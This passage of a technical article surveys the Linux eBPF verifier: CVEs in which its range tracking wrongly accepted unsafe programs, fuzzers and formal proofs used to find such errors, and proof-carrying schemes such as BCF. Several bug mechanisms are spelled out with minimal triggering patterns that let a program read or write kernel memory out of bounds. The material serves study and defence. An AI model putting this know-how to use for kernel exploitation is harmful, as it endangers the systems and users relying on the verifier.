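Joining can lose the link between a flag and another value, as described earlier for programs that test a flag instead of a pointer, and difference constraints don't always preserve that link. Suppose the flag is 0 and a length is 100 on one path, while the flag is 1 and the length is 8 on another. After the join, the analysis can't infer from a flag of 1 that the length is 8, so PREVAIL's method has to reject a write that uses this length into an 8-byte buffer, even if the program has checked that the flag is 1.

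Jowett calls tests "correlated branches" when the outcome of one determines the outcome of another. Alden says they are fairly common in programs that take a lock only under some condition and later release it under the same condition. LLVM can also create them when it avoids repeating a test.

Gershuni and colleagues had concluded that precise analysis of eBPF programs doesn't require separate paths. Both findings can be right, because the programs changed. The 2019 benchmark ran on Linux 4.19, in which eBPF programs had no spin locks and could not look up sockets that they would later have to release. The kernel gained both features soon afterwards. Programs now depend much more on the verifier keeping track of which path it is on.

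If Linux switched to joins, it would therefore reject programs that users already run, and it might not save time on ordinary programs. State pruning removes many duplicate paths, and the Linux verifier was the faster of the two throughout the 2019 benchmark. Its developers have instead improved particular weak points, for instance by letting the verifier finish checking an iterator loop after a few visits.

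Jowett proposed running PREVAIL inside LLVM during compilation, to warn when an optimisation made a program harder to verify. Programs would still have to pass the kernel's verifier. This would be difficult in practice because PREVAIL analyses bytecode, while LLVM optimises an earlier form of the program. José Marchesi, who works on another compiler, GCC, thought GCC might be able to do this because it can undo an optimisation after checking the result. Another participant objected that their code had to run on many kernels, each with a different verifier, so building any single verifier into the compiler would not be enough.

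## How has the verifier come to accept unsafe programs?

The verifier accepts an unsafe program when its description of the program's state leaves out a state the program can reach. In the earlier notation, some step breaks the rule f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a)), and a register can then hold a number outside the set the verifier has recorded for it. Most of the documented cases began with a change meant to reduce false rejections or make checking faster.

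Some programs do harm without any such error. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bugs that pass the verifier in Linux 6.8. In one of them, a tracing program sends user space a buffer it has only partly filled, and the rest contains what look like kernel pointers. The verifier deliberately allows this for programs with tracing rights. In each of the cases below, by contrast, the verifier drew a false conclusion.

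### A wrong result for "or"

In January 2026, Starovoitov and Mohan (2026) made the verifier more precise about a pattern that compilers produce. An arithmetic right shift by 63 fills a register with copies of its sign bit, so the result is either 0 or −1. ANDing that result with a constant *K* gives 0 or *K*. To find both values exactly, the verifier now splits the path in two at the AND, one with −1 and one with 0.

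The verifier saved the second path as if it had already executed the "and", with 0 as the result. This is correct, because 0 and *K* is 0. But the same code also handled "or", and 0 or *K* is *K*, as OSV's *CVE-2026-31413* (2026) explains. With *K* = 8, the two paths look like this:

| Path | Before the instruction | Real result of "or 8" | Result the verifier recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1 | −1 |
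| Second | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Wade (2026), in *selftests/bpf*, turned this into a test with an 8-byte map value, whose valid offsets are 0 to 7. On the second path the program accesses offset 8, but the faulty verifier checked offset 0 and accepted the access. The one-line fix by Wade (2026) sends the second path back to the "or" with 0 in the register, so the verifier's ordinary code for that instruction computes 8.

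### Why one wrong bit is enough

The recorded and real values differ here only in the bit worth 8. An error of 1 would have been just as serious, because a program can multiply the error. If the verifier has recorded 0 but the register holds 1, then after multiplication by a million the recorded value is still 0, while the register holds a million.

The verifier's multiplication is sound, so it covers every result for the numbers in the recorded set, but not necessarily the result for a number outside that set. The verifier therefore carries the mistake through any number of correct steps. When the program adds the register to a pointer, the verifier compares an offset of 0 with the size of the map value and accepts the access, which the machine code does not check again.

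An access meant to stay within a map value of a few bytes can therefore reach data belonging to any other part of the kernel, including the records that determine each process's rights.

### Confusing a register with its lower half

Several of the older bugs concern the lower 32 bits of a register. The confusion of signed and unsigned values in Linux 4.9 was an early related bug. In CVE-2017-16995, a program moves the 32-bit number −1 into a register. The 32-bit instruction sets the upper half to zero, so the register holds 4,294,967,295, but the verifier extended the sign and recorded −1 for the whole register. If the program then compared the register with −1, the verifier treated the two as always equal and never checked the branch for unequal values, which was the one that ran.

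Two later bugs are easiest to see in decimal, with a two-digit number standing for a register, its tens digit for the upper half and its last digit for the lower half. In CVE-2020-8835, the verifier calculated the range of the lower half by taking the minimum and maximum of the whole register and keeping only the lower half of each. For a number between 1 and 11, both limits end in 1, so this method would give 1 as the only possible last digit, even though the number could be 5.

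In CVE-2021-31440, the verifier used a register's minimum possible value as the minimum for its lower half whenever that value fit there. This is valid only if the register's maximum possible value fits too. The same mistake in decimal would be to conclude that any number that is at least 1 has a last digit of at least 1, when 10 ends in 0.

The other two involve bitwise operations. For OR, the verifier calculated signed bounds for the lower half by taking the unsigned bounds of the whole register and cutting off the excess bits (CVE-2020-27194). In CVE-2021-3490, the 32-bit code skipped its calculation when both lower halves were known exactly, because the 64-bit code was expected to set the bounds. The 64-bit code did so only when the whole registers were known, so the old bounds remained if only the lower halves were. For example, the bitwise AND of 1 and 2 is 0, but the lower half could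 keep its old minimum of 1.

Fastabend added 32-bit bounds in Linux 5.7 so that the verifier would stop rejecting ordinary C code. CVE-2020-27194, CVE-2021-31440 and most of CVE-2021-3490 came from that change. CVE-2020-8835 came from an earlier attempt to solve the same problem.

A register's old bounds caused another verifier bug in 2026. Some security programs can read the return value of the kernel hook they are attached to, and the verifier has a range of possible return values for each hook. According to BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), the verifier intersected this range with the bounds the destination register had before the load. If the register had held the constant 0 and the hook could return anything from −4,095 to 0, the verifier would treat the return value as exactly 0. The fix discards the old bounds before applying the hook's range.

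### Cases the rules left out

CVE-2022-23222 came from an incomplete list of pointer types, not an arithmetic error. The verifier has to forbid arithmetic on a pointer that may be null, and it did this with a list of forbidden types. Linux 5.8 added new types of possibly-null pointers, including the result of a helper that reserves space in a ring buffer, but nobody added them to the list. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that copies the helper's result from r0 to r1, adds 1 to r1, and only then compares r0 with null. If r0 is null, the verifier treats all copies of it, including r1, as 0, although r1 is actually 1.

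A later redesign made "may be null" a flag that can be set on any pointer type, so a single test also covers pointer types added in the future.

In another case, the verifier failed to check one of the paths a program could take. The old packet-load instructions from classic BPF end the current function and return 0 if the load goes past the end of the packet. Linux later allowed them in functions that other parts of a program call, but the verifier never simulated the failed load there, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53090 kernel* (2026). If such a function returned 1 after every successful load, the verifier would treat 1 as its only possible result, even though it would return 0 when the packet was too short.

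### Skipping a path that was not covered

State pruning is sound only if the stored state covers the new one. In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier missed a dependency while marking the registers whose values matter. For example, a program might continue only if r6 is at most r9, then use r6 as an offset. On the first path r9 is 4, so r6 is at most 4 and the access is safe. The verifier walked back and marked r6 as important, but not r9, even though the limit on r6 came from r9. If a second path arrived with 4,000 in r9, the verifier ignored the difference and skipped checking that path.

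The register links added to the verifier in 2024 led to a similar bug. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081 kernel* (2026) describes a stored state in which r3 is r2 + 10 and a new one in which r3 is r4 + 10. If the program next checks that r2 is at most 5, r3 is at most 15 in the stored state. In the new state, the check limits r2 but leaves r3's bounds unchanged. The verifier compared the identifiers of r2 and r3 separately, so it did not detect that r3 was linked to a different register in the new state.

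The Linux project's public record gives this bug a severity of 7.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* rates it "Moderate" because only root may use eBPF on Red Hat systems. Most of the bugs in this section are far less useful to an attacker on systems where ordinary users can't load eBPF programs.

### An upper half that still held old data

The verifier assumes that every 32-bit instruction clears the upper half of its destination register. Some processors don't do this automatically, so the JIT compiler has to add an instruction that does. To avoid adding one everywhere, the verifier records which 32-bit instruction last wrote each register, and marks that instruction if the program later reads all 64 bits.

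In CVE-2024-53125, the verifier narrowed the range of one register and copied the new range to a linked register. It also copied its record of which instruction had last written the register's lower 32 bits. The verifier uses that record to mark instructions after which the upper 32 bits must be cleared, so it could mark the wrong instruction. The instruction that should have been marked then left old data in the upper half of the register, making the verifier's recorded range false.

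The same error became possible in a second way in Linux 6.18, which switched to static liveness analysis. Previously, when the verifier skipped a path because a stored state covered it, it still passed on the information that later code would read all 64 bits of a register. The new analysis recorded which registers the program would read, but not how much of each. Kim (2026), in *bpf, s390*, reported in July 2026 that an instruction on a skipped path could therefore be left without its mark on s390x, IBM's mainframe architecture. Kim had found the error with the help of AI. The security company STAR Labs SG also reported it, according to Zingerman's patch.

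Zingerman's side-by-side comparison of the two analyses couldn't reveal this error, because their results could match for every stack slot even when one of them failed to track register widths.

### How long the errors lasted

The CVE-2026-31413 error lasted about two months but reached users of older kernels because the maintainers had already copied the January change into three stable series. CVE-2024-53125 went unnoticed for almost four years.

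| Bug | Affected kernels | Found by | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-16995 | Up to 4.14.8 | Jann Horn, Google Project Zero | Extend the sign only in 64-bit moves |
| CVE-2020-8835 | 5.4.7 to 5.6.0 | Manfred Paul | Remove the calculation |
| CVE-2020-27194 | 5.7 to 5.8.14 | Simon Scannell, with a fuzzer | Use the lower half's own bounds |
| CVE-2021-3490 | 5.7 to 5.12.3 | Manfred Paul | Always update the lower half's bounds |
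| CVE-2021-31440 | 5.7 to 5.12 | Manfred Paul | Copy bounds only if both fit |
| CVE-2022-23222 | 5.8 to 5.15.14 | A researcher known as tr3e | Forbid arithmetic on all possibly-null pointers |
| CVE-2023-2163 | 5.4 to 6.2 | Google's fuzzer Buzzer | Mark both registers in a comparison |
| CVE-2024-53125 | 5.10 to 6.11 | Lonial Con | Keep each register's own note |
| CVE-2026-31413 | 6.12.75–79, 6.18.16–20, 6.19.6–10 | Daniel Wade wrote the fix; it names no other finder | Execute the "or" on both paths |
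| s390x error | 6.18 to at least 7.2-rc4 | Min-gyu Kim; STAR Labs SG | Track reads of the upper half |

New errors keep appearing. In March 2026, the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'bpf-fixes'* brought in seven fixes, three of them to value tracking. One was Wade's. Another corrected how linked registers handle a cleared upper half. The third was for instructions that reverse a number's bytes, where the verifier had left the result linked to registers that held the original number.

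### How people find wrong acceptances

Cash rewards have helped uncover verifier bugs. Manfred Paul exploited CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490 at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition that paid $30,000 for each. He sold a third, CVE-2021-31440, to the bounty programme run by the competition's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative.

The verifier is harder to test automatically than most kernel code. A fuzzer usually detects a bug when something crashes, but when the verifier wrongly accepts a program, the system call succeeds. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, the standard kernel fuzzer, on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours. It executed about 140 million inputs and reached 47% of the code blocks in the verifier's main file. It found three kinds of crash, all in the ring buffer, and no verifier bugs.

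The kernel's own warning about contradictory ranges helps only a little, because it often concerns branches that can never run, and a range can be wrong without being contradictory. The warning topped the list of open problems in syzbot's *Monthly bpf report (Feb 2026)* (2026), with 16,793 occurrences.

Buzzer tests the verifier by running the programs it accepts. Each program does random arithmetic, adds the result to a pointer into an array map, and writes a known value there. If the verifier is right to accept the program, the write should land inside the array. If Buzzer can't find the value there after running the program, the verifier must have been wrong about the offset. Buzzer found CVE-2023-2163 this way and, in 2024, a second bug, CVE-2024-41003. Chen and colleagues point out that Buzzer uses only one program type, one kind of map and a few helpers, and detects only errors in numeric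 ranges that end in a bad pointer.

BVF, which Hao Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, can detect a wider range of errors. After the verifier accepts a program, BVF adds checks to the program's memory accesses. Since a verified program should never make an invalid access, any alarm from these checks indicates that the verifier wrongly accepted the program. BVF also watches for warnings from kernel functions that the program calls, such as warnings about incorrect locking. It found eleven new bugs, six of them in the verifier.

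Both tools need an actual violation. State embedding, which Sun and Zhendong Su presented at the OSDI conference in 2024, can find the false belief before it does any damage:

1. Run an accepted program and record a real value, for example that r6 is 5 at a certain instruction.
2. Insert a test at that point: if r6 is 5, perform a forbidden operation.
3. Give the new program to the verifier.

The verifier should reject the new program, because a real run has shown that the program would reach the forbidden operation. If the verifier accepts it, the verifier's range for r6 wrongly excludes 5. This check doesn't require the correct range. In one month, the method uncovered 15 previously unknown logic errors, two of which an attacker could have used to gain administrator rights. It only tests values that occur in its runs, so it may miss an error that affects a few rare numbers.

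*BRF* (Hung and Amiri Sani, 2023) tests the helpers, maps and other code that runs after verification, rather than the verifier itself. A program must pass the verifier to reach that code, but only 19.5% of the programs that Syzkaller tried to load did so. BRF generates C source code according to rules taken from the verifier's error messages, and 98% of its inputs pass. It found four vulnerabilities, all in the runtime, but it cannot detect when the verifier's verdict is wrong.

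AI models now also produce many reports, and their quality varies widely. Kim's was real and serious. But in the same month, Starovoitov (2026), in *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, complained that people were forwarding AI-generated patches they had not reviewed, and that three out of four were wrong. He announced that the maintainers would ignore any fix submitted without a program that reproduces the bug. Unfounded claims aren't limited to AI. In 2025, someone posted a set of supposed eBPF vulnerabilities to a security mailing list. The maintainers concluded that none was a security issue, according to an exchange quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *Linux kernel*.

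### The verifier's share of eBPF defects

Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF defects from 2016 to 2025 and assigned them to components:

| Component | Defects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime (helpers, maps and the kernel code they use) | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| JIT compilers | 222 | 8% |
| User-space tools | 172 | 6% |

(The four counts add up to one less than the total. A chart elsewhere in the study has lower counts, with the verifier at 17.4%.)

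The runtime's higher defect count is plausible, since it is much larger and handles many operations at once. Among 642 defects examined more closely, the largest group was 135 concurrency errors in the runtime. The verifier had 114 defects, including 30 in numeric reasoning, 29 in pointer types and 21 in combining or pruning states.

However, 88.2% of the defects come from commits that fixed something, 7.1% from public vulnerability records and 4.7% from syzbot. The shares therefore mostly show where developers have made repairs. A harmless warning counts as much as an error that exposes the whole kernel, and a bug that took several commits to repair can count more than once. Chen and colleagues found 5% duplicates in a sample of 200 commits.

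This way of counting probably overstates the runtime's share of the bugs. A crash leaves a report, and the developer who fixes it usually mentions it in the commit message, so the fix is easy to find. A bug that makes the verifier accept unsafe programs can disappear unnoticed when other code changes. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* used automated proof to find 27 previously unknown bugs in older kernels, and unrelated patches had already removed them. A search for commits that fix bugs would probably miss those patches.

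There is also a bias in the other direction, because not all 520 verifier defects would let an unsafe program through. In the sample, 20 of the 114 were faults in the verifier's own code rather than in its analysis of programs. The study doesn't report how many of the 520 would have led the verifier to accept an unsafe program.

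## Can the verifier itself be proved correct?

Fuzzers test the verifier only on the programs they generate. In Linux 7.1, the four ranges and the tnum for one register take up 512 bits, so an instruction with two operands could start from far too many combinations to test individually. A proof can cover all of them at once. So far, researchers have proofs for one part of the verifier, its calculations with ranges and tnums.

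### The condition for one instruction

The soundness rule given earlier, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a)), is for an instruction with one input, but most eBPF instructions have two. Let *f* be the real instruction and *F* the verifier's version of it, called an abstract operator. *F* is sound if, for all descriptions a₁ and a₂ and all numbers x₁ and x₂,

x₁ ∈ γ(a₁) and x₂ ∈ γ(a₂) ⇒ f(x₁, x₂) ∈ γ(F(a₁, a₂)).

Whenever two numbers fit the verifier's descriptions of them, the result of running the real instruction on those numbers must fit the description that the verifier calculates. For example, if r1 is between 0 and 100 and r2 is between 3 and 5, the description of their sum has to include 7 + 4 and every other possible sum. Up to Linux 7.1, a number has to fit all five descriptions of its register, and the result has to fit all five new ones.

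A conditional jump doesn't calculate a new number, so the verifier only narrows its descriptions of existing ones. This narrowing is correct if the descriptions on each branch still include every number that leads to that branch.

### From C code to a formula

A team at Rutgers University first wrote such formulas by hand. According to LWN's *Leading items* (2025), this worked for addition but not for multiplication, so they designed a new multiplication algorithm that they could prove sound. Linux adopted it in version 5.14. In *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2024), Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues recall that the kernel developers cared more about the proof than about the gain in speed.

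Formulas written by hand go out of date when the C code changes. The team therefore built Agni, which generates them from the kernel's source. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, describe how it works:

1. A compiler turns the verifier's C code into LLVM's intermediate language, which is simpler than C.
2. Agni merges the functions that update a register's description into one function and fixes the instruction, for example as a 32-bit "or". LLVM's optimiser then deletes the code for all other instructions.
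3. Agni translates each remaining step into an equation between strings of bits. The step `y = x + 3` becomes the equation y = x + 3 for 64-bit numbers that wrap around.
4. Agni adds the soundness condition and passes everything to Z3, an automatic solver. Z3 searches for two descriptions and two matching numbers whose real result does not fit the new description. If there are none, the operator is sound for every input.

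The translation is manageable because this part of the verifier, about 2,100 lines in Linux 5.19, has no recursion and the code Agni translates has no loops. Agni covered 36 instructions. It left out multiplication, for which Z3 ran out of time, and the researchers checked that only for 8-bit numbers. (The later Rocq proof covers the tnum part of multiplication at every width.)

### From a counterexample to a program

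At first, every kernel version failed. Even in 5.19, Z3 found counterexamples for six operators, the 64-bit and 32-bit forms of "and", "or" and "xor". But a counterexample may start from descriptions that the verifier never produces. Every operator ends with the shared corrections described earlier, in which the ranges and the tnum tighten one another, so the next instruction always starts from corrected descriptions. When Vishwanathan and colleagues limited the condition to corrected descriptions, the six operators passed, and every operator was proved sound from Linux 5.13 to 5.19.

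Older kernels still failed. To find out whether a failure could affect a real program, Agni tries to generate one that triggers it. It assumes that each register starts out either exactly known or completely unknown. For a faulty "or", it tries that instruction alone, then every sequence of two and then three instructions that ends in "or". For each sequence, Z3 searches for operands that make the verifier's description exclude the real result.

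This work, which covered 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19, found the 27 old bugs mentioned in the previous section. For about 97% of the violations, Agni produced a program of at most three instructions to trigger them. When the researchers ran these programs on the affected kernels, the results matched Z3's prediction in every case they checked. Agni found no program for 11 violations, 3 in Linux 4.14 and 8 in 5.5. Triggering these may take four or more instructions, a length at which the search timed out, or it may be impossible.

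The figure of 27 may overstate the number of separate mistakes. It seems to count each combination of an operator and a kind of description, and one faulty operator can fail for all five kinds.

### Six operators that were wrong on their own

Adding the shared corrections to the formula also made it much larger. By LWN's account, the formula for one operator had about 5,000 lines, of which only about 700 described the operator itself. As kernel developers made the corrections more precise, checking took longer, and from Linux 6.4 on it no longer finished. Shachnai and colleagues solved this by checking the operators and the corrections separately:

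| Kernel | Time with one large formula | Time with separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.14 | about 2.5 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.13 | about 10 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.19 | about 36 hours | under 15 minutes |
| 6.4 | no result after weeks | under 15 minutes |
| 6.8 | no result | under 30 minutes |

The corrections don't correspond to any eBPF instruction, so their condition is simply that they never lose a value. If *S* stands for the corrections,

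x ∈ γ(a) ⇒ x ∈ γ(S(a)).

The combination of an operator and the corrections is sound if both are sound, but if either is unsound, checking them separately doesn't show whether the combination is sound. The six bitwise operators therefore had to be sound without the corrections.

They set signed bounds incorrectly. Suppose a program uses "and" to combine two registers that each have a signed range of 0 to 10 but an unsigned range that still allows every number. The verifier calculated an unsigned range of 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 for the result. Because neither input could be negative, it copied these limits to the signed range. Read as a signed number, 2⁶⁴ − 1 is −1, so the signed range ran from 0 to −1 and contained nothing, even though the result could be 8, for example, if both registers held 8.

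In a real kernel, the corrections would already have narrowed both unsigned ranges to 0 to 10, so no program could trigger the error. But the operators relied on those corrections, so a later change to them could have exposed the error. The patch by Vishwanathan (2024), *Fix latent unsoundness in and/or/xor value tracking*, copies the limits only if they are still in the right order when read as signed numbers. Otherwise, it marks the signed range as unknown. Linux 6.10 included the fix. Santosh Nagarakatte, one of the Rutgers researchers, told kernel developers that it left the verifier's precision unchanged.

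Agni was now fast enough to run regularly. In their 2024 slides, *Agni*, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues report that it had been checking three kernel branches every day for a month: one for eBPF fixes, one for new eBPF features and Torvalds's main branch. Checking had already slowed again in that month, and they were considering splitting the corrections into three parts. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* lists the tool as part of the kernel's continuous integration, the automatic tests that run as the code changes.

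Agni's published results extend to the first test version of Linux 7.1. Linux 7.2 replaced the four ranges with circular numbers, so proofs about the old range operators don't apply to the new ones.

### Checking circular numbers before the merge

Zingerman checked the new operations with CBMC, a model checker for C. CBMC also turns code into a formula and searches for a counterexample, but the developer writes the condition as an ordinary C test. A test of addition can take any two arcs and any number from each, then assert that the sum of the numbers lies in the sum of the arcs. Yu lists four operations that Zingerman proved correct before the merge in April 2026: addition, negation, intersection and the check for whether one arc contains another. Zingerman also used CBMC earlier that month to review another developer's change to the old ranges.

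The first fix, for the pruning mistake described earlier, came one day after the new code. On the ring of 16 numbers, an arc from 7 through 15 to 0 has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 15, so the verifier would have treated a new value of 3 as covered even though 3 is outside the arc. The test that Zingerman had proved correct would have given the right answer, but the pruning code didn't use it, and no proof about the operations could reveal that.

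Zingerman keeps the CBMC tests in his own repository. Yu has proposed adding CBMC to the kernel's eBPF tests, which would let developers repeat the proofs after every change. At present, proofs and code can easily become separated. A later patch on syzbot rewrites some of the circular-number code and links to Lean proofs in another outside repository. When Sun proposed a simpler `tnum_step`, Dwivedi wanted the Lean proof in the commit message because links can break. Sun told Zingerman that the proof relied mainly on an automatic procedure, so reading it would give people little insight.

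### What the proofs take for granted

The condition for an operator assumes that its inputs are described correctly ("if x₁ fits a₁"). So if the first descriptions in a program are correct and every step preserves correctness, all later descriptions are correct too. But Agni proves only that arithmetic and comparisons preserve correctness, and a real program also calls functions, uses pointers, takes locks and follows many paths.

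Agni's theorem does not apply when an operator's input description is already wrong, which can happen after a function call. For example, the verifier once wrongly assumed that certain kernel functions never return negative numbers. If one of them does and the program adds 1 to the result, a sound addition operator still produces a wrong description.

Several of the bugs in the previous section were also outside Agni's scope. CVE-2022-23222 came from a missing pointer type, and CVE-2023-2163 from a missing mark that led the verifier to prune an unsafe path. Agni has no condition for whether a program releases its references and locks. The faulty "or" of 2026 also seems to fall outside the published condition. That condition has one result for each arithmetic instruction, but the verifier had split the path and saved a second state.

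The proofs also depend on other software. A mistake in LLVM, Z3 or Agni's own translation could make an unsound operator appear sound.

Srinivas Narayana, another member of the Rutgers team, presented a plan to extend the proofs to pruning in 2025. According to *Leading items*, he listed eight conditions for correct pruning:

- Four are basic assumptions about how the kernel calls the verifier and what makes a program safe. People have to check these by hand.
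- One is the soundness of arithmetic, which Agni covers.
- One is the correctness of analyses such as liveness.
- One is that the verifier correctly recognises when a stored state covers a new one.
- The last is that it ignores differences between states only when they don't affect safety.

The last condition is the hardest. In Narayana's example, r3 is 52 on one path and between 5 and 25 on another. If the rest of the program is safe for any r3 below 64, the verifier can treat the two states as equivalent. Let *Q* be the set of all situations from which the rest of the program runs safely, and *G* the wider state that the verifier accepts in place of both. Pruning is correct if

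γ(G) ⊆ Q.

This is easy to check for one program, but the proof has to hold for every program. Narayana wants to compare the verifier with an algorithm for calculating *Q* that already has a proof, using an exhaustive set of tests. The difficulty is showing that the tests are exhaustive. He also suggested that the kernel could use such an algorithm directly, because the pruning code in Linux 6.12 missed some chances to skip paths.

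### A theorem that holds when there is nothing to check

Even for arithmetic and comparisons, the proofs left out the contradictory states that arise on impossible branches. For example, the earlier register must be 15, so the program can never take a jump that requires it to be at most 10. Agni's condition requires the narrowed description to include every number for which the program takes the jump. There are no such numbers, so any description satisfies the condition, even a range from 15 to 10. The next instruction then starts from a description that fits no number, so its condition is satisfied too.

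Agni could therefore prove every operator sound while the kernel kept reporting contradictory ranges. In their work on dead branches, Vishwanathan and colleagues count more than three years of such reports, with targeted patches from Linux 5.19 to 7.1. The theorem was true, and a branch that can never run can't corrupt memory in normal execution, but the theorem did not rule out the false rejections that took a Cilium cluster offline. Fuzzers that look for errors while programs run also miss these contradictions, because the branches never run.

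The researchers used a solver to trace how contradictions arise in Linux 7.1. If a description fits at least one number, arithmetic and the shared corrections always produce another that does. Only a jump on an impossible branch can produce a description that fits no number. Later instructions can then turn that description into a range whose minimum is visibly above its maximum, or back into one that looks ordinary, so the kernel may warn long after the jump or never.

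One error on an always-false branch did matter for security, because processors can start executing a branch before determining whether the program takes it. Agni had missed this error, but according to its developers' 2024 slides, it now has an optional setting that essentially checks both branches.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

Kernel developers generally support this work, and some have used Agni to check their own changes. But Agni takes a lot of effort to maintain. For Linux 6.8, the Rutgers team had to rebuild much of the translation because changes to the C code led the compiler to produce new patterns. In 2025, Nagarakatte expected Agni to stop working once the kernel required LLVM 15, which drops type information that Agni needs.

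Nagarakatte would prefer the developers to write the verifier in a specification language and generate both the C code and the formulas from it. A smaller step would be to add structured comments to the existing code, for example to specify argument types. Borkmann asked how anyone would make sure the comments matched the code. Nagarakatte agreed that this was a problem but considered it much easier than analysing C without LLVM. Another participant objected that developers would have yet another language to learn.

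The pruning code changes even faster than the arithmetic code. A timeline from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025) lists two of the liveness changes described above in 2025 alone, and another followed in Linux 7.1. A proof of the stack-slot analysis in use when Narayana gave his talk would already have needed two major revisions. He asked the developers to include him in discussions of any new feature that might affect pruning, so that the team could consider the proof before the code was finished.

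## Can a program carry a proof of its own safety?

The verifier has to work out why a program is safe, using only the bytecode and type information. In proof-carrying code, the program's author does this work instead and supplies a proof with the program, so the kernel only has to check the proof. The method relies on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. To find two numbers whose product is 8,051, most people would have to try one candidate after another, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is an answer.

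George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996, with packet filters as their test case. The kernel publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may access only the packet and its own scratch memory. The programmer uses a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to show that the filter's machine code obeys this policy, and attaches the proof to the code. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the filter, and then runs the machine code without further tests.

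The kernel has to trust the proof checker and the logical rules it applies, but not the filter's author, the compiler or the theorem prover. If an attacker changes the code, the proof no longer matches it and the kernel rejects the filter, unless the changed code still obeys the policy.

*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) proposed ExoBPF, a system in which the kernel would only check proofs that eBPF programs are safe. Developers could then build stronger analyses in user space without adding code to the kernel. The proofs relied on a formal definition of eBPF in Lean.

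According to Cai and colleagues, ExoBPF's proofs turned out to be very large, and its team ended the project. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *VEP* that ExoBPF's users also had to write specifications for bytecode and know how to use a theorem prover.

### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, who also developed state embedding, presented the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) at the SOSP conference in 2025. BCF keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only where the verifier would otherwise reject the program. Sun, in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, describes the procedure:

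1. The verifier fails to show a safety condition *C*, for example that a write ends inside a buffer. It goes back along the current path to find the instructions that affected the registers involved.
2. It goes through these instructions again, but records exact formulas instead of ranges. An unknown number becomes a symbol such as *u*, and subtracting it from 800 gives "800 − *u*". The branch conditions on the way form the path condition *P*.
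3. It builds the formula P ∧ ¬C, which means "the program takes this path and *C* is false".
4. The kernel saves the verifier's state and returns the formula to the tool that is loading the program. The tool passes it to cvc5, an automatic solver like Z3. If no values make the formula true, cvc5 produces a refutation, a series of steps that derives a contradiction from the formula.
5. The tool submits the refutation to the kernel. The kernel checks that it starts from the verifier's formula and that every step follows a permitted rule. The verifier then updates its description of the registers and continues from where it stopped.

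If P ∧ ¬C has no solution, C is true whenever the program takes this path. If it has a solution, no refutation exists, and the verifier rejects the program as before.

The verifier can also request a proof that a path is impossible. In Sun's example, a program ANDs copies of a sign bit with −134, which gives 0 or −134. One branch runs only if the result is −136. The verifier's description of the register's possible values includes −136, so it follows the branch, finds a read of an uninitialised register and rejects the program. With BCF, cvc5 refutes the path condition in 715 steps and the verifier drops the branch.

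Starovoitov and Mohan later changed the verifier to handle this kind of pattern, and their change introduced the faulty "or" of CVE-2026-31413. BCF is meant to avoid that risk by making the verifier more precise without adding new rules to it for each pattern.

### The 800-byte program in 33 steps

The verifier rejects the program with two stack traces because it tracks the second trace's start and limit separately. Let *u* be the length of the first trace and *o* the offset where the second one starts. The second trace can reach at most byte t = o + (800 − u), so the verifier needs a refutation of

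0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and t > 800.

The start *o* equals *u*, but this isn't obvious from the formula. The program extends *u* from 32 to 64 bits to add it to a pointer, and the bounds check then uses the lower 32 bits of the result. Cai and colleagues list the proof's steps, numbered from 0. The proof takes up 852 bytes, including the formula's terms.

| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 3–22 | *o* = *u*, once the conversions between 32 and 64 bits are removed |
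| 1, 2, 23, 24 | *t* = *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800 |
| 0, 25–29 | *t* > 800 is false, because 800 is not greater than 800 |
| 30, 31 | The formula to be refuted includes *t* > 800 |
| 32 | Contradiction |

The proof never uses the limits on *u*, because *u* cancels out whatever its value.

### How many programs BCF rescued

With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in at most about three seconds. Cai and colleagues measured 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the certificates they checked inside the kernel. These times don't include cvc5's search for a proof, during which the verifier has to wait.

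The 512 programs come from projects such as Cilium and Calico, whose sources Sun and Su compiled with different compilers and settings. From the resulting 1,588 object files, they removed those for which the verifier had processed the same numbers of instructions and states. Because the programs are not a sample of what developers typically write, the result shows that BCF can repair many rejections caused by the compiler, but not how often developers would need it.

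Starovoitov looked through many of the files and found lots of the failures were similar. He asked what gaps remained beyond three patterns described in the BCF paper, because if there were only a few, it might be simpler to fix them in the verifier. Sun agreed that many cases were alike but gave others that he considered hard to fix with small changes. In one, a program checks a copy of the lower half of r8 and continues only if the copy is at most 499. It later keeps the lowest nine bits of r8 and uses them as an offset into a 501-byte map value. The offset can't exceed 499, but the verifier no longer connects r8 with the copy, so it treats offsets up to 511 as possible.

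Sun posted the 17 patches in November 2025 as a request for comments, with three more sets to follow. The 17 patches enable BCF only for privileged users. Starovoitov described his questions as "not a review yet". A year later, Cai and colleagues still had to add the patches to a test version of Linux 6.19 for their experiments, which suggests that the kernel had not adopted them.

### Making the proofs before loading

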